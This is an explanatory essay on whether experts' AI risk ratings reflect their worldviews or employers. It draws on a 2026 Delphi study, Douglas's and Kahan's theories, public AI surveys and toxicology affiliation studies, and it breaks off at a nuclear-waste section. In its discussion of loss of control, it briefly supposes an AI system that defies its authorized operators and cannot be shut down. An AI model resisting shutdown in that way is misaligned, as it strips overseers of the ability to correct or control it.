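# Do AI Risk Judgments Track the Worldviews and Institutions of the Experts?

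## What an AI risk rating measures and why the raters matter

An AI risk rating is a number an expert gives for how likely a particular danger from artificial intelligence is to cause harm, or how bad the harm would be, over a given period and on a given scale. Researchers collect these ratings in surveys, forecasting panels and structured consultations to help governments and companies decide which dangers to deal with first. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and about whether the main concern should be AI-assisted cyberattacks, lost jobs or systems that pursue goals of their own. These disagreements may partly reflect where the experts work, what they trained in, which country they live in and how they think society should be run.

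An expert's rating is evidence about a danger only if the rating would tend to be different had the danger been different. Showing that the expert's employer or values predict the rating doesn't settle this. Suppose that everyone at some agency would call a danger high whether or not it was. Hearing one of them call it high would then give you no information about the danger. Now suppose that staff there call a danger high 90% of the time when it is high and 45% of the time when it is not. They may still say "high" more often than outsiders do, so the employer still predicts the answer. But they are twice as likely to say it when the danger is high as when it is not, so a listener should raise their estimate of the danger.

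### The Delphi study of June 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports AI risk ratings from a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. The core team came from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies the foundations of progress in computing. They recruited 272 experts and collected the first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they showed the panel histograms of the previous round's ratings and the written comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

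The panel rated 24 risks over the five years to 2030, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. For each risk and scenario, an expert spread 100 points, which work as probabilities, over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Numbering the levels 1 to 5 gives a mean severity, so an expert who puts 50 points on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic has a mean of 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.7.

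These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise in it | Mean chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 3.49 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 3.49 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 3.49 |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 3.47 |
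| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 3.44 |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Under pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), and inequality and power centralization (11% each).

False information makes the top five by mean rating, although its chance of catastrophe is well below that of dangerous capabilities, because its raters put more of their points on the levels just below catastrophic. The mean also gives the step from negligible to minor the same weight as the step from severe to catastrophic, which few people would accept if asked directly.

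The intervals also describe uncertainty about the average, not how far apart the experts are. If all 120 self-declared specialists rated dangerous capabilities, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points among individuals. Since the mean is 21.5% and no estimate can fall below zero, many experts probably gave single-digit estimates and a minority gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues confirm that disagreement about severity was greatest in the tails. They also warn that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They add that 18 risks above 10% do not imply a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because the panel never assessed that chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

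### One ladder for deaths, dollars and democracy

The experts worked from a grid with ten columns, one for each kind of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. The top row defines catastrophic harm and lists more than a million deaths or an existential threat to humanity, losses of $100 billion or more, global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in", and a total surveillance state. Where several types of harm are possible, the highest level applies, according to MIT FutureTech's page charting the severity ratings.

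That rule has a large effect on the numbers. An expert who saw a 2% chance of reaching the top row in each of the ten columns, and thought the columns were independent, should report an 18% chance of catastrophe. The 21.5% figure therefore covers all ten kinds of outcome, not just a million deaths. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) correctly gave the public a list of outcomes joined by "or", but readers will probably remember the deaths.

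Another panel shows that the definition of an event can greatly change a risk rating even when the experts' views of AI stay the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' forecasts for two events with very different thresholds. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

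The Delphi ladder also compares harms that have no common unit. The bottom of the catastrophic level equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. The equivalent figure is $10,000 at the top of the severe level and about $1 million at the top of the substantial level. Nobody on the team proposed these dollar values. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. But experts still have to place outcomes on the ladder, and those who see that the anchors don't match will rely on their own sense of which outcomes are worse.

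Two invented experts, Ana and Ben, are rating the risk of power centralization. Both see a 20% chance that by 2030 the ruling parties of several large countries will have used AI surveillance, without mass killing, to make themselves impossible to vote out for decades. Both expect harm they would rate as substantial in the other 80% of cases. Ana thinks decades of such rule are as bad as a million deaths, so she rates them as catastrophic, under "lock-in". Ben thinks they are terrible but less bad than that, so he rates them one level lower, where the grid lists "authoritarian takeover".

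Ana reports a 20% chance of catastrophe and a mean severity of 3.4. Ben reports 0% and 3.2. Their average chance of catastrophe is 10%, the figure that made the headlines, but neither of them believes it. They already agree on all the evidence about AI, so evidence can't settle their disagreement. Conversely, two experts can both write 20% when one is thinking of an engineered pathogen and the other of a stock market crash.

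A severity score combines a probability with a value judgment. People with different politics might share a forecast but give different scores because they disagree about how bad the outcome would be. A difference in scores would therefore not be enough to show that politics had distorted their view of the facts.

Some of the differences come from neither forecasts nor values, only from reading the form differently. Comments in the study's supplement show this happening:

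- One panelist pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries, out of work for a year, would count as a catastrophe even in a future that was going well overall.
- Another wrote that AI scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast.
- A third could not tell whether to measure absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI.

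The choice of baseline can greatly change an expert's rating. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that rate, cumulative losses would pass $100 billion within five years. An expert who attributes all of those losses to AI would have to rate catastrophe as certain, while one who counts only the losses AI adds could assign most of the probability to less severe outcomes. Vasco Grilo raised a similar worry in reply to *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), which announced the study. He suggested that if the probabilities would barely change when experts considered every source of risk, AI may just have become associated with risks that existed anyway.

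### Who sat on the panel

The study records an employer type for 227 of the experts. Of these, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organizations, 30 at companies outside frontier AI, 20 at other organizations and 12 in government. Only 9 worked at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general models. Among the 211 with a recorded region, 79% were in North America or Europe, so the headline figures are mostly the judgments of Western researchers. Another 17 were in Asia, 3 in Latin America and 2 in Africa.

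The panel's makeup affects the average rating only if the groups judge the risk differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier company staff put the probability of some catastrophe at 10% and everyone else put it at 22%. If 4% of the panel came from those companies, the average would be about 21.5%. If half did, it would be 16%. The difference would come entirely from who was on the panel, and pooling formulas have to address how to weight such groups.

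Recruitment could also bias the results. The team invited 826 people through its own database and through referrals, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more about it than their peers, and that their experts are specialists in risk rather than forecasters with a track record.

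Experts rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise. This is a sensible way to get informed answers, but it gave each of the 24 risks a different panel, ranging from 163 self-declared specialists on lack of transparency to 34 on environmental harm. People who specialize in a danger may have done so because they already thought it serious. Only one question presented all 24 risks to every expert, and it asked them to choose their top three concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but twentieth by severity.

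The University of Queensland says the researchers limited the possible influence of individual interests by collecting answers anonymously and reporting them in aggregate. Anonymity does let a company employee say something unwelcome without the boss finding out. But it doesn't correct for beliefs people have sincerely absorbed at work, and averaging cancels only biases that point in different directions. Reporting in aggregate also makes it harder for readers to check whether experts' employers affect their answers.

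The study's data are public, but no one appears to have published a breakdown of the ratings by the raters' employer or country. The paper and its supplements do not include one. The results site, MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lets visitors sort by sector and actor, but these are the sectors and actors the panel was judging. The severity and concern charts in MIT FutureTech's *Delphi findings* compare risks and scenarios, not groups of respondents.

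A breakdown would have limited statistical power in any case. If frontier company staff claimed expertise at the same rate as everyone else, about four of them rated dangerous capabilities. Given the spread among individual ratings, their average would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Comparing university staff with all the others would be more feasible, but a gap under about ten points could still easily be due to chance.

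### Correlation, cause and error

Even a clear gap between groups would leave most of the question open, because people run together three claims that need different evidence.

A survey that records employers can show that ratings correlate with group, meaning that the groups' averages differ. This is weak evidence that the group causes the rating, meaning that the same person would have given a different number in a different job. Worried people may seek out safety organizations and unworried ones may join companies, in which case the opinion came before the employer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow people as they change jobs, or at least compare people who had similar training and views beforehand.

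Showing that an employer influenced a rating doesn't show that the rating is wrong. An engineer who joins a frontier company may become more worried, or less, after seeing models that outsiders have not seen. In that case the employer has changed the rating by supplying better evidence. A panel whose groups all agree can also be badly wrong if everyone on it shares the same mistake, so the absence of a correlation between group and rating proves little about accuracy. Showing that a rating is wrong requires outcome data, or an independent estimate good enough to stand in for it. Part of a severity score can never be tested this way. By late 2030 it should be possible to count deaths and dollars, but no count will settle whether Ana or Ben placed authoritarian rule on the right level.

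There are four competing explanations for why experts disagree about AI risk. The first is that worldviews, meaning stable preferences about how society should be ordered, shape which risks people see, as the anthropologist Mary Douglas proposed in grid-group theory and the legal scholar Dan Kahan in his theory of cultural cognition. The second is that employers and professions shape which risks people see, through the problems they assign, the evidence they provide and the opinions they reward. The third, from psychologists working in the psychometric paradigm, is that ratings depend on features of the hazard, such as dread and unfamiliarity. The fourth is that experts forecast different things and believe in different causal routes from AI to harm. In support of this, *Why They Disagree* (2025) finds that forecasts make up about 26% of the root disagreements over existential risk, compared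 with 11% of premises overall.

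## The view that worldviews shape which risks experts see

Nobody can attend to every danger. A company that deploys an AI system could worry about thieves copying it, staff losing their skills, customers believing its mistakes or regulators banning it. Evidence can show how serious each danger is, but only after someone has decided to look into it. Scholars who explain risk judgments by worldview argue that this decision depends on how people think society should be ordered. They accept that the dangers are real, but argue that people pay most attention to the ones that count against institutions they already dislike.

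On this view, expertise only partly reduces the influence of worldviews, because training teaches experts how to measure a danger but not which dangers are most worth measuring. Most of the experts in the Delphi study had probably chosen their specialty long before anyone asked them to estimate a probability. Values can also influence judgments about AI risk more than judgments about aviation or medical risk, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

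### Grid and group

Douglas built her theory on the anthropology of taboo. She noticed that people often blame sickness and famine on neighbours who have broken the rules, and that the blame helps to keep the rules in force. In *Natural Symbols* (1970), she set out two axes for comparing ways of life. Grid is how far rules and ranks fix what a person may do. Group is how far membership of a group governs a person's life. Each can be high or low, which gives four ways of life:

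- Hierarchical life is high on both. Everyone has a set place in a larger whole, as in an army. Hierarchists trust the proper authorities to manage dangers, and they fear disorder and disobedience.
- Egalitarian life is high on group and low on grid. Members have close ties but reject ranks, as in a commune. Egalitarians think of nature as fragile and fear the damage that powerful institutions may do to it.
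- Individualist life is low on both. People make their own bargains, as traders do in a market. Individualists think of nature as robust, see opportunity in risk, and fear limits on enterprise.
- Fatalist life is high on grid and low on group. People live under rules they had no part in making, with no group to support them, as a casual labourer might. Fatalists think of nature as unpredictable and see little point in planning.

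In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the scheme to American disputes over air pollution and nuclear power. They argued that each group focuses on dangers that support the institutions it already prefers. In their account, egalitarians tend to fear environmental disaster because the threat of one would justify restricting the commerce that makes people unequal. Individualists resist the same warnings because acting on them would interfere with private business, and hierarchists resist them because the warnings discredit the people in charge.

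The anthropologist Åsa Boholm objected that this view explains a belief by how it helps sustain a way of life, without showing how that benefit leads any particular person to hold the belief. For example, a commune may last longer if its members fear the outside world, but it doesn't follow that this is why they fear it.

### Kahan's version

Kahan's theory of cultural cognition offers a psychological explanation for why worldviews would shape which risks people see. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but they can lose friends and respect over it if everyone around them believes the opposite. So, usually without noticing, people accept studies that support their group's position and look for faults in studies that don't. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. An AI researcher whose colleagues all regard talk of extinction as science fiction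 could lose friends and respect by taking it seriously, and so could a safety researcher who came to think the danger was small.

Kahan also replaced the four ways of life with two questionnaire scales. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale measures whether people think authority should follow fixed social roles. One of its items is "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The individualism–communitarianism scale measures whether people think individuals should secure their own well-being without collective help or interference. The usual short form has six items for each scale. Everyone gets a score on both, so someone can be a hierarchical individualist or an egalitarian communitarian, but the scales don't identify fatalists. Douglas complained that this conception of values followed American political disputes too closely, which matters for any panel with experts from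 several countries.

The two theories also disagree about where a worldview comes from. Douglas attributes it to the institution someone lives in, so a researcher who left a start-up for a ministry should gradually come to fear different things. Kahan measures it with questionnaires and treats it as a personal trait that people keep when they change jobs.

In a national US survey published in 2012, Kahan, Ellen Peters and their colleagues found that people with different worldviews disagreed more about climate change the better they were with numbers and science. Egalitarian communitarians were more worried the higher they scored, while hierarchical individualists were less worried. On average, people with higher scores were no more worried. If the disagreement came from ignorance, it should have shrunk among the high scorers. Kahan thinks skilled reasoners are better at defending their group's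 position. He doesn't see this as a failing of one political side, and in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013) he reported evidence against the idea that conservatives are especially prone to it.

A less damning explanation for the widening gap is that numerate people may follow the debate more closely, and so know better what the sources they trust have concluded. The survey can't separate this from motivated reasoning. On either explanation, being clever and well informed, as most experts are, doesn't bring people with different worldviews closer to agreement.

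### Predictions for AI

Neither Douglas nor Kahan made predictions about the AI dangers in this table. The predictions are derived from their theories:

| AI danger | Who should rate it highest | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Egalitarians | It would justify breaking up large companies and sharing control of AI |
| Discrimination | Egalitarians | The harm is a ranking of people by race, sex or wealth, which egalitarians reject |
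| Misuse by outsiders | Hierarchists | The culprits stand outside the established order, and the remedies are licences, vetting and secrecy |
| Loss of control | Egalitarians or hierarchists | It can be a story about reckless companies or about a subordinate that disobeys |
| Over-regulation | Individualists | The harm is interference with free exchange |

Fatalists have no row of their own because they should expect harm from every source. They should differ from the other groups in believing that precautions make little difference, so in the Delphi study they would give nearly the same ratings under "business as usual" and "pragmatic mitigations".

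The 24 risks in that study don't include over-regulation, so an individualist on the panel who worried about it could express this only indirectly, by giving the listed risks low ratings.

The theory can explain opposite findings about who fears loss of control most. Egalitarians could fear it because profit-seeking companies have released something that nobody can recall, like a chemical spill. Hierarchists could fear it because a machine has stopped taking orders it should obey, and because the remedy is stronger supervision by authorized people. A supporter of the theory could give the first explanation if a survey found that egalitarians worried most, and the second if hierarchists did, so neither result would count as evidence for the theory. Power concentration raises the same problem, since an individualist may not mind a dominant company but may fear a government that controls all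 the large computers.

Researchers could avoid this problem by describing one event in two ways. Half the experts would estimate the chance that a company, racing for profit, builds a system it can't shut down. The others would estimate the chance that a system defies its authorized operators and they can't shut it down. If worldviews affect the estimates, egalitarians should give higher numbers than hierarchists for the first description and lower numbers for the second. This reversal should not appear if experts respond only to evidence about AI.

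### Whether expertise protects

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues used this kind of design to study the legal profession. They asked whether professional training protects people from identity-protective cognition, and had 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public rule on two invented cases that depended on an ambiguous law.

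In one case, the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, where the law forbade depositing junk or debris. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the United States illegally, and the other half that they were construction workers building a border fence. In the second case, a police officer had warned a family-planning centre that a job applicant belonged to the opposing side in the abortion debate. The centre supported abortion rights in the version half the participants read, and opposed abortion in the other. Participants had to decide whether the officer had "knowingly" broken a law against leaking such information if he didn't know the law existed.

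These details affected how the public read the law, though they should not affect how anyone reads it. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the construction workers. The pattern reversed among egalitarian communitarians, with 52% ruling against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers.

Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much likelier people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their worldview. These are the averages over both cases:

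| Group | Effect of worldview, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Public | 22 (16 to 28) |
| Law students | 12 (−2 to 26) |
| Lawyers | 2 (−12 to 16) |
| Judges | −5 (−17 to 7) |

The judges were clearly less affected than the public, but the study was too small to rule out a slight effect on them. According to Kahan and colleagues, the judges' results were 20 times as consistent with no effect as with a 10-point effect, but only about three times as consistent with no effect as with a 5-point effect. The lawyers' results fitted no effect and a 5-point effect equally well.

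All the participants also rated how serious various risks were to health, safety or prosperity, and on these non-legal questions the same judges divided sharply by worldview. Egalitarian communitarian judges were much more worried about global warming than hierarchical individualist judges. Hierarchical communitarian judges were more worried about legal marijuana than egalitarian individualist ones. The lawyers and students divided along the same lines, and Kahan and colleagues found no sign that legal training or years as a judge had narrowed the gaps.

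Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgment protects people only inside their own field. They draw on Howard Margolis, who argued that experts rely on pattern recognition. Over years of practice, professionals build up a stock of typical cases and learn from reviewing their successes and failures which features to notice. The judges noticed the legally relevant features and passed over the politics. Kahan and colleagues think that climate scientists and other risk experts probably have similar protection, which would seriously weaken the worldview explanation. But they add that a study of the scientists themselves would be stronger evidence, and surveys of toxicologists and nanotechnology researchers come closer to that.

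The protection would extend to AI experts to the degree that their task resembles a judge's. A security engineer who assesses cyberattacks sees many of them and soon learns which assessments were wrong, but someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 has no earlier catastrophes to learn from. Judges also share a body of law and long training in how to read it, while AI experts come from computer science, economics, law and philosophy.

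The Delphi severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, and nobody is a specialist in all of them, which adds to the difficulty. A computer scientist assessing whether AI will bring down democracies may be no better protected from the influence of worldview than a judge rating the risk of global warming.

Some questions that experts answer also depend on values. In an earlier experiment discussed by Kahan and colleagues, Richard Redding and N. Dickon Reppucci gave judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' politics predicted whether they treated the research as decisive for the penalty's constitutionality, but not whether they would admit it as evidence. Constitutionality is partly a moral question, so the political split over it need not be a bias. The same is true if egalitarian and hierarchical experts, like Ana and Ben, score the severity of authoritarian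 rule differently.

### Worldviews in public opinion about AI

Most of the evidence on worldviews and AI comes from surveys of the public, and few of these measured worldviews in Douglas's or Kahan's sense. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, using questions adapted from Kahan's to measure individualism and egalitarianism. It also measured general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. Participants said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and its regulation by government.

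O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared a statistical model that allowed values to influence attitudes to AI directly with one that set that influence to zero. The first fitted the answers better, and they describe the four values together as strongly predictive. But some of that strength may come from overlap between the technology scale and the questions about AI. One item on the scale was "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", and people who agree with that would be expected to be less favourable towards AI. The results relevant to Douglas and Kahan are those for individualism and egalitarianism, but even these concern support for AI and its regulation, not estimates of risk.

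The model also assumes that values cause attitudes to AI and not the reverse. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that AI was too small a part of public debate to change anyone's basic values. That's reasonable for the public in 2021, but less so for experts who have spent years thinking about AI. An expert who becomes convinced that machines will replace most workers may come to favour redistribution as a result, and would then look like an egalitarian whose values had produced the forecast.

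O'Shaughnessy and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 425 master's students who had just finished a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. Most had jobs in computing, though only 12% worked directly in AI. The students were less individualist and more egalitarian than the public, yet their support for using AI was 1.17 points higher on a five-point scale. This is the opposite of what we would expect if egalitarian values alone made people wary of a technology that large companies control. But the students were also less sceptical of technology and knew more about it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one value. The student sample was also too small for the full model, so we can't tell from this survey whether the egalitarians among them differed from the individualists.

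In *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) measured political attitudes, which overlap with worldviews but aren't the same. They placed respondents on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales, then compared the third at each end, about 1,080 people in each group.

The results fit the prediction about discrimination. When asked about police use of facial recognition, 24% of people on the left picked discrimination as a concern, against 9% on the right. For software that decides who is eligible for welfare payments, the figures were 23% and 8%. People on the left were also more likely to worry about lost jobs. For robotic care assistants, 62% of them raised this concern, against 44% on the right.

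The libertarian–authoritarian comparison is better evidence for Douglas's central idea, because people's views depended on what the AI was used for. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive scores mean that benefits outweigh concerns, authoritarians gave police facial recognition 1.6 and libertarians gave it 0.7. The order reversed for driverless cars, which authoritarians rated −0.9 and libertarians −0.4. This reversal is what one would expect if people consider whose power a technology increases, and a general liking or fear of AI couldn't produce it.

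The prediction about regulation was less accurate. Laws restricting AI would make 76% of people on the left more comfortable with the technology, but also 70% of those on the right. Libertarians were more favourable to such laws than authoritarians (77% to 67%). This is less surprising given that the British scale asks about tradition, obedience and punishment. Its "libertarians" are socially liberal and needn't favour free markets, so they are not Douglas's individualists. Sippy and colleagues also found that most of the links between politics and overall views of AI remained after controlling for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills, but were fairly weak.

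In the American studies that Sippy and colleagues summarize, conservatives tend to regard AI as risky but still oppose regulating it. This fits the theory poorly, because Douglas and Wildavsky would expect people who dislike a remedy to play down the danger it is meant to address.

Other researchers have inferred worldviews without measuring them. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analysed the answers of 5,255 American adults to a Pew Research Center survey of August 2024, using latent class analysis, which groups people by which answers tend to occur together. The survey questions covered people's concern about six AI risks, such as impersonation, bias and job loss, and included three general questions about excitement, trust and regulation.

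The analysis produced four groups. The largest, at 43%, were mostly "very concerned" about all six risks. Another 29%, whom Rafe and colleagues label "Extreme Alarm", were mostly "extremely concerned" about all six. Another 18% were "somewhat concerned", and the remaining 11% had mixed views and trusted AI the most. The "Extreme Alarm" group also saw speeding, drunk driving and other hazards on local roads as more serious than the other groups did. Rafe and colleagues see this as support for Douglas and Wildavsky because, they argue, a worldview should affect judgments of many different hazards.

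That reading is hard to accept because Douglas and Wildavsky's theory says people select which dangers to fear, so those who fear one danger more should fear another less. Egalitarians should stress discrimination, and hierarchists should stress misuse by outsiders. A group that is extremely concerned about everything, including other people's driving, looks more like a group of anxious people, or of people who tend to choose the last option on a scale. The six AI questions all used the same five-point scale, and Rafe and colleagues found that answers within a group were still more alike than their model allows, which they attribute partly to the shared format.

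Politics also did little to predict who fell into which group. The odds of being in the alarmed group rather than the largest one were 20% higher for Republicans than for Democrats, but fell by 10% with each step towards the conservative end of a five-point scale. Since party and ideology had opposite associations, it's hard to attribute the pattern to a single political worldview. The full set of predictors, which also included age, sex, education, income, race and region, gave a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where zero would mean that the predictors didn't help at all.

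In another large American survey, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (*Trust, experience, and innovation*, 2025) found that concern about AI varied with trust in science, experience of chatbots, and whether people preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. A preference for precaution is closer to a worldview than party membership is, but it is also close to an opinion about risk, so its link with concern about AI explains less than it seems to.

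### How much of the disagreement worldviews explain

Critics of the theory have long objected that worldviews are only weakly linked to perceived risk. From the late 1990s, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that worldview scales explain only about 5 to 10% of the variance in perceived risk, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the average. Even at 10%, 90% of the variance would remain among people with identical worldviews. Sjöberg concluded that the theory leaves out most of what makes people differ about risk.

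Defenders reply that the early questionnaires were poor. Sjöberg tested scales designed by Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky. Kahan and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Wen Xue and others as evidence that Kahan's newer scales measure worldviews better than the alternatives. Random error in a questionnaire makes real connections look weaker, and the standard correction divides the explained variance by the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In the study of judges, the reliability was 0.64 for the individualism scale and 0.65 for the scale for risks such as drugs and terrorism. With measures that noisy, Sjöberg's 5 to 10% of variance explained would become 12 to 24%. But the same correction would raise the figures for rival explanations, so it doesn't show that worldviews matter more than those explanations.

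A better reply is that the share depends on the hazard. If the test statistics that Kahan and colleagues report come from the full sample, they imply that worldviews accounted for about a fifth of the variance in ratings of environmental risks, but only about 3% in ratings of drugs, teenage pregnancy and terrorism. They chose both sets of risks because earlier studies had shown that people divide over them by worldview. So a fifth is probably near the top of the range, and Sjöberg's figure is a reasonable guess for hazards where people's views haven't become a sign of political loyalty.

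Even some of that fifth may be circular. The psychologist Sander van der Linden has objected that cultural cognition uses people's opinions to explain their opinions. People's answers about whether government interferes too much will predict their answers about pollution if they hear the pollution question as one about regulating industry. The objection has less force against the experiment with the water containers, because Kahan and colleagues changed only the identity of the defendants and measured the effect on the verdicts.

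Worldviews can matter a great deal to a panel of experts even if they explain only a small share of the variance in its ratings. If they explained 5 to 10% of the variance in the Delphi ratings for dangerous capabilities, giving every expert the same worldview would reduce the standard deviation only from about 27 percentage points to about 26, so nearly all the disagreement would remain. But experts one standard deviation to the egalitarian side of the average would differ from those equally far to the hierarchical side by 12 to 17 points on average, which is a large gap when the mean estimate is 21.5%.

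## The view that employers and professions shape risk judgments

The institutional explanation holds that experts' work shapes how they judge risks, whatever they think about how society should be ordered. On this view, someone who designs a product and someone who tests whether it harms people would judge its risks differently, even if they had the same worldview and degree. The best evidence comes from surveys that asked toxicologists, nuclear scientists and nanotechnology experts about hazards in or near their own fields.

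### Four routes from a job to a risk rating

Staff at two institutions can come to rate the same danger differently by four routes:

- Selection: people join institutions they already agree with. A chemist who thinks the public exaggerates the danger of pesticides is more likely to apply to a pesticide manufacturer.
- Interest: pay, funding and career prospects reward some opinions more than others. A manufacturer loses money if its product turns out to be dangerous, while a safety institute may lose its grants if the danger turns out to be small.
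- Socialization: people absorb assumptions from their colleagues and daily routines, often without noticing.
- Knowledge: different jobs show people different evidence. An operator sees thousands of hours in which nothing goes wrong, and an accident investigator sees the failures.

Each route predicts something different about a person who changes employer:

| Route | Before the move | In the new job | After leaving it |
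|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already agrees with the new colleagues | No change | No change |
| Interest | Agrees with the old colleagues | Quick change, mainly on questions that affect the employer's income | Quick change back |
| Socialization | Agrees with the old colleagues | Slow drift on anything colleagues often discuss | Slow fading |
| Knowledge | Agrees with the old colleagues | Change on seeing new evidence, limited to what it bears on | The change lasts |

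Suppose an AI researcher leaves a company for a safety charity and a month later gives a higher estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Interest could explain the change, because the researcher's salary no longer depends on the company's success. Selection could also explain it, if the researcher already held the higher estimate privately and left because of it. An anonymous survey taken before the resignation could distinguish the two explanations.

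Each route should affect the answers to a different set of questions, so the surveys of toxicologists, nuclear scientists and nanotechnology experts can provide clues even though they did not follow people from one job to another.

### Toxicologists and animal cancers

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) compared how American toxicologists and the public think about chemical risks. Their questionnaire, which 170 members of the Society of Toxicology completed, covered the importance of dose, the value of animal and bacterial tests, and general attitudes to chemicals. In a shorter article with the same title, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

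Researchers call this an affiliation effect, a difference in risk judgments between experts with different employers that remains after accounting for field and training. Everyone in the survey was a toxicologist, so discipline probably explains little of the difference.

Slovic and his collaborators then ran similar surveys in two other countries. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, had replies from 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993, and Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, had replies from 312 British ones in 1994. Both surveys included a general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. They also included a statement about cancer, that if a study finds a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. These are the shares who agreed:

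| Survey and statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, cancer | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada, general | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Canada, cancer | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain, general | 52% | 37% | 50% |
| Britain, cancer | 30% | 39% | 35% |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least willing to accept that animal cancers predict human ones. The gap between industry and university toxicologists was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian and British gaps could each be due to chance, since their margins of error are about 20 and 13 points. The evidence for a real difference is the large American gap and the fact that industry ranked last in all three countries.

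In Britain, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did, and Neil and colleagues report a similar tendency in the United States. But industry toxicologists were much less confident once a test had found cancer, by 26 points in Canada and 22 in Britain. The interest explanation predicts this pattern. A clean result helps a company sell its product and a finding of cancer may get the product banned, so its staff benefit from trusting the tests except when they find cancer.

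Toxicologists also have a scientific reason to make this distinction. Test animals often receive very high doses, which can poison cells and cause cancers that lower doses would not. In Britain, 86% of toxicologists agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate human risk for reasons like this. Government toxicologists there, who have no products to sell, were also 15 points less confident when a test had found cancer. Canadian industry toxicologists had more experience working with humans than the others did, so they may have known more about which animal results apply to humans.

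People who worry less about hazards in general may also be more willing to work in industry. British academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to call suntanning, alcohol and nuclear reactors moderate or high risks. Selection of this kind is a simpler explanation than employers' interests, because few chemical companies benefit from playing down the danger of suntanning, and those that make sunscreen would benefit from stressing it.

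The proportion of women in each group explains only a little of the difference. Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards higher than men did, and they made up 38% of the academics and 23% of the industry group. But even if women were 30 percentage points more likely than men to call suntanning a moderate or high risk, this would create a gap of only about 5 points between universities and industry.

Toxicologists think institutions slant what they publish about risk. STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009) reports a survey of 937 American toxicologists by a research group at George Mason University. Among those who rated the American Chemistry Council, which represents the chemical industry, 57% said it understated chemical risks. Among those who rated Greenpeace, 96% said it overstated them. But both organizations publish partly to persuade, so these ratings are weak evidence of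 what their scientists privately believe. STATS also didn't break down the answers by employer, so the survey doesn't show how much the toxicologists' own jobs affected their answers.

### Scientists and nuclear waste

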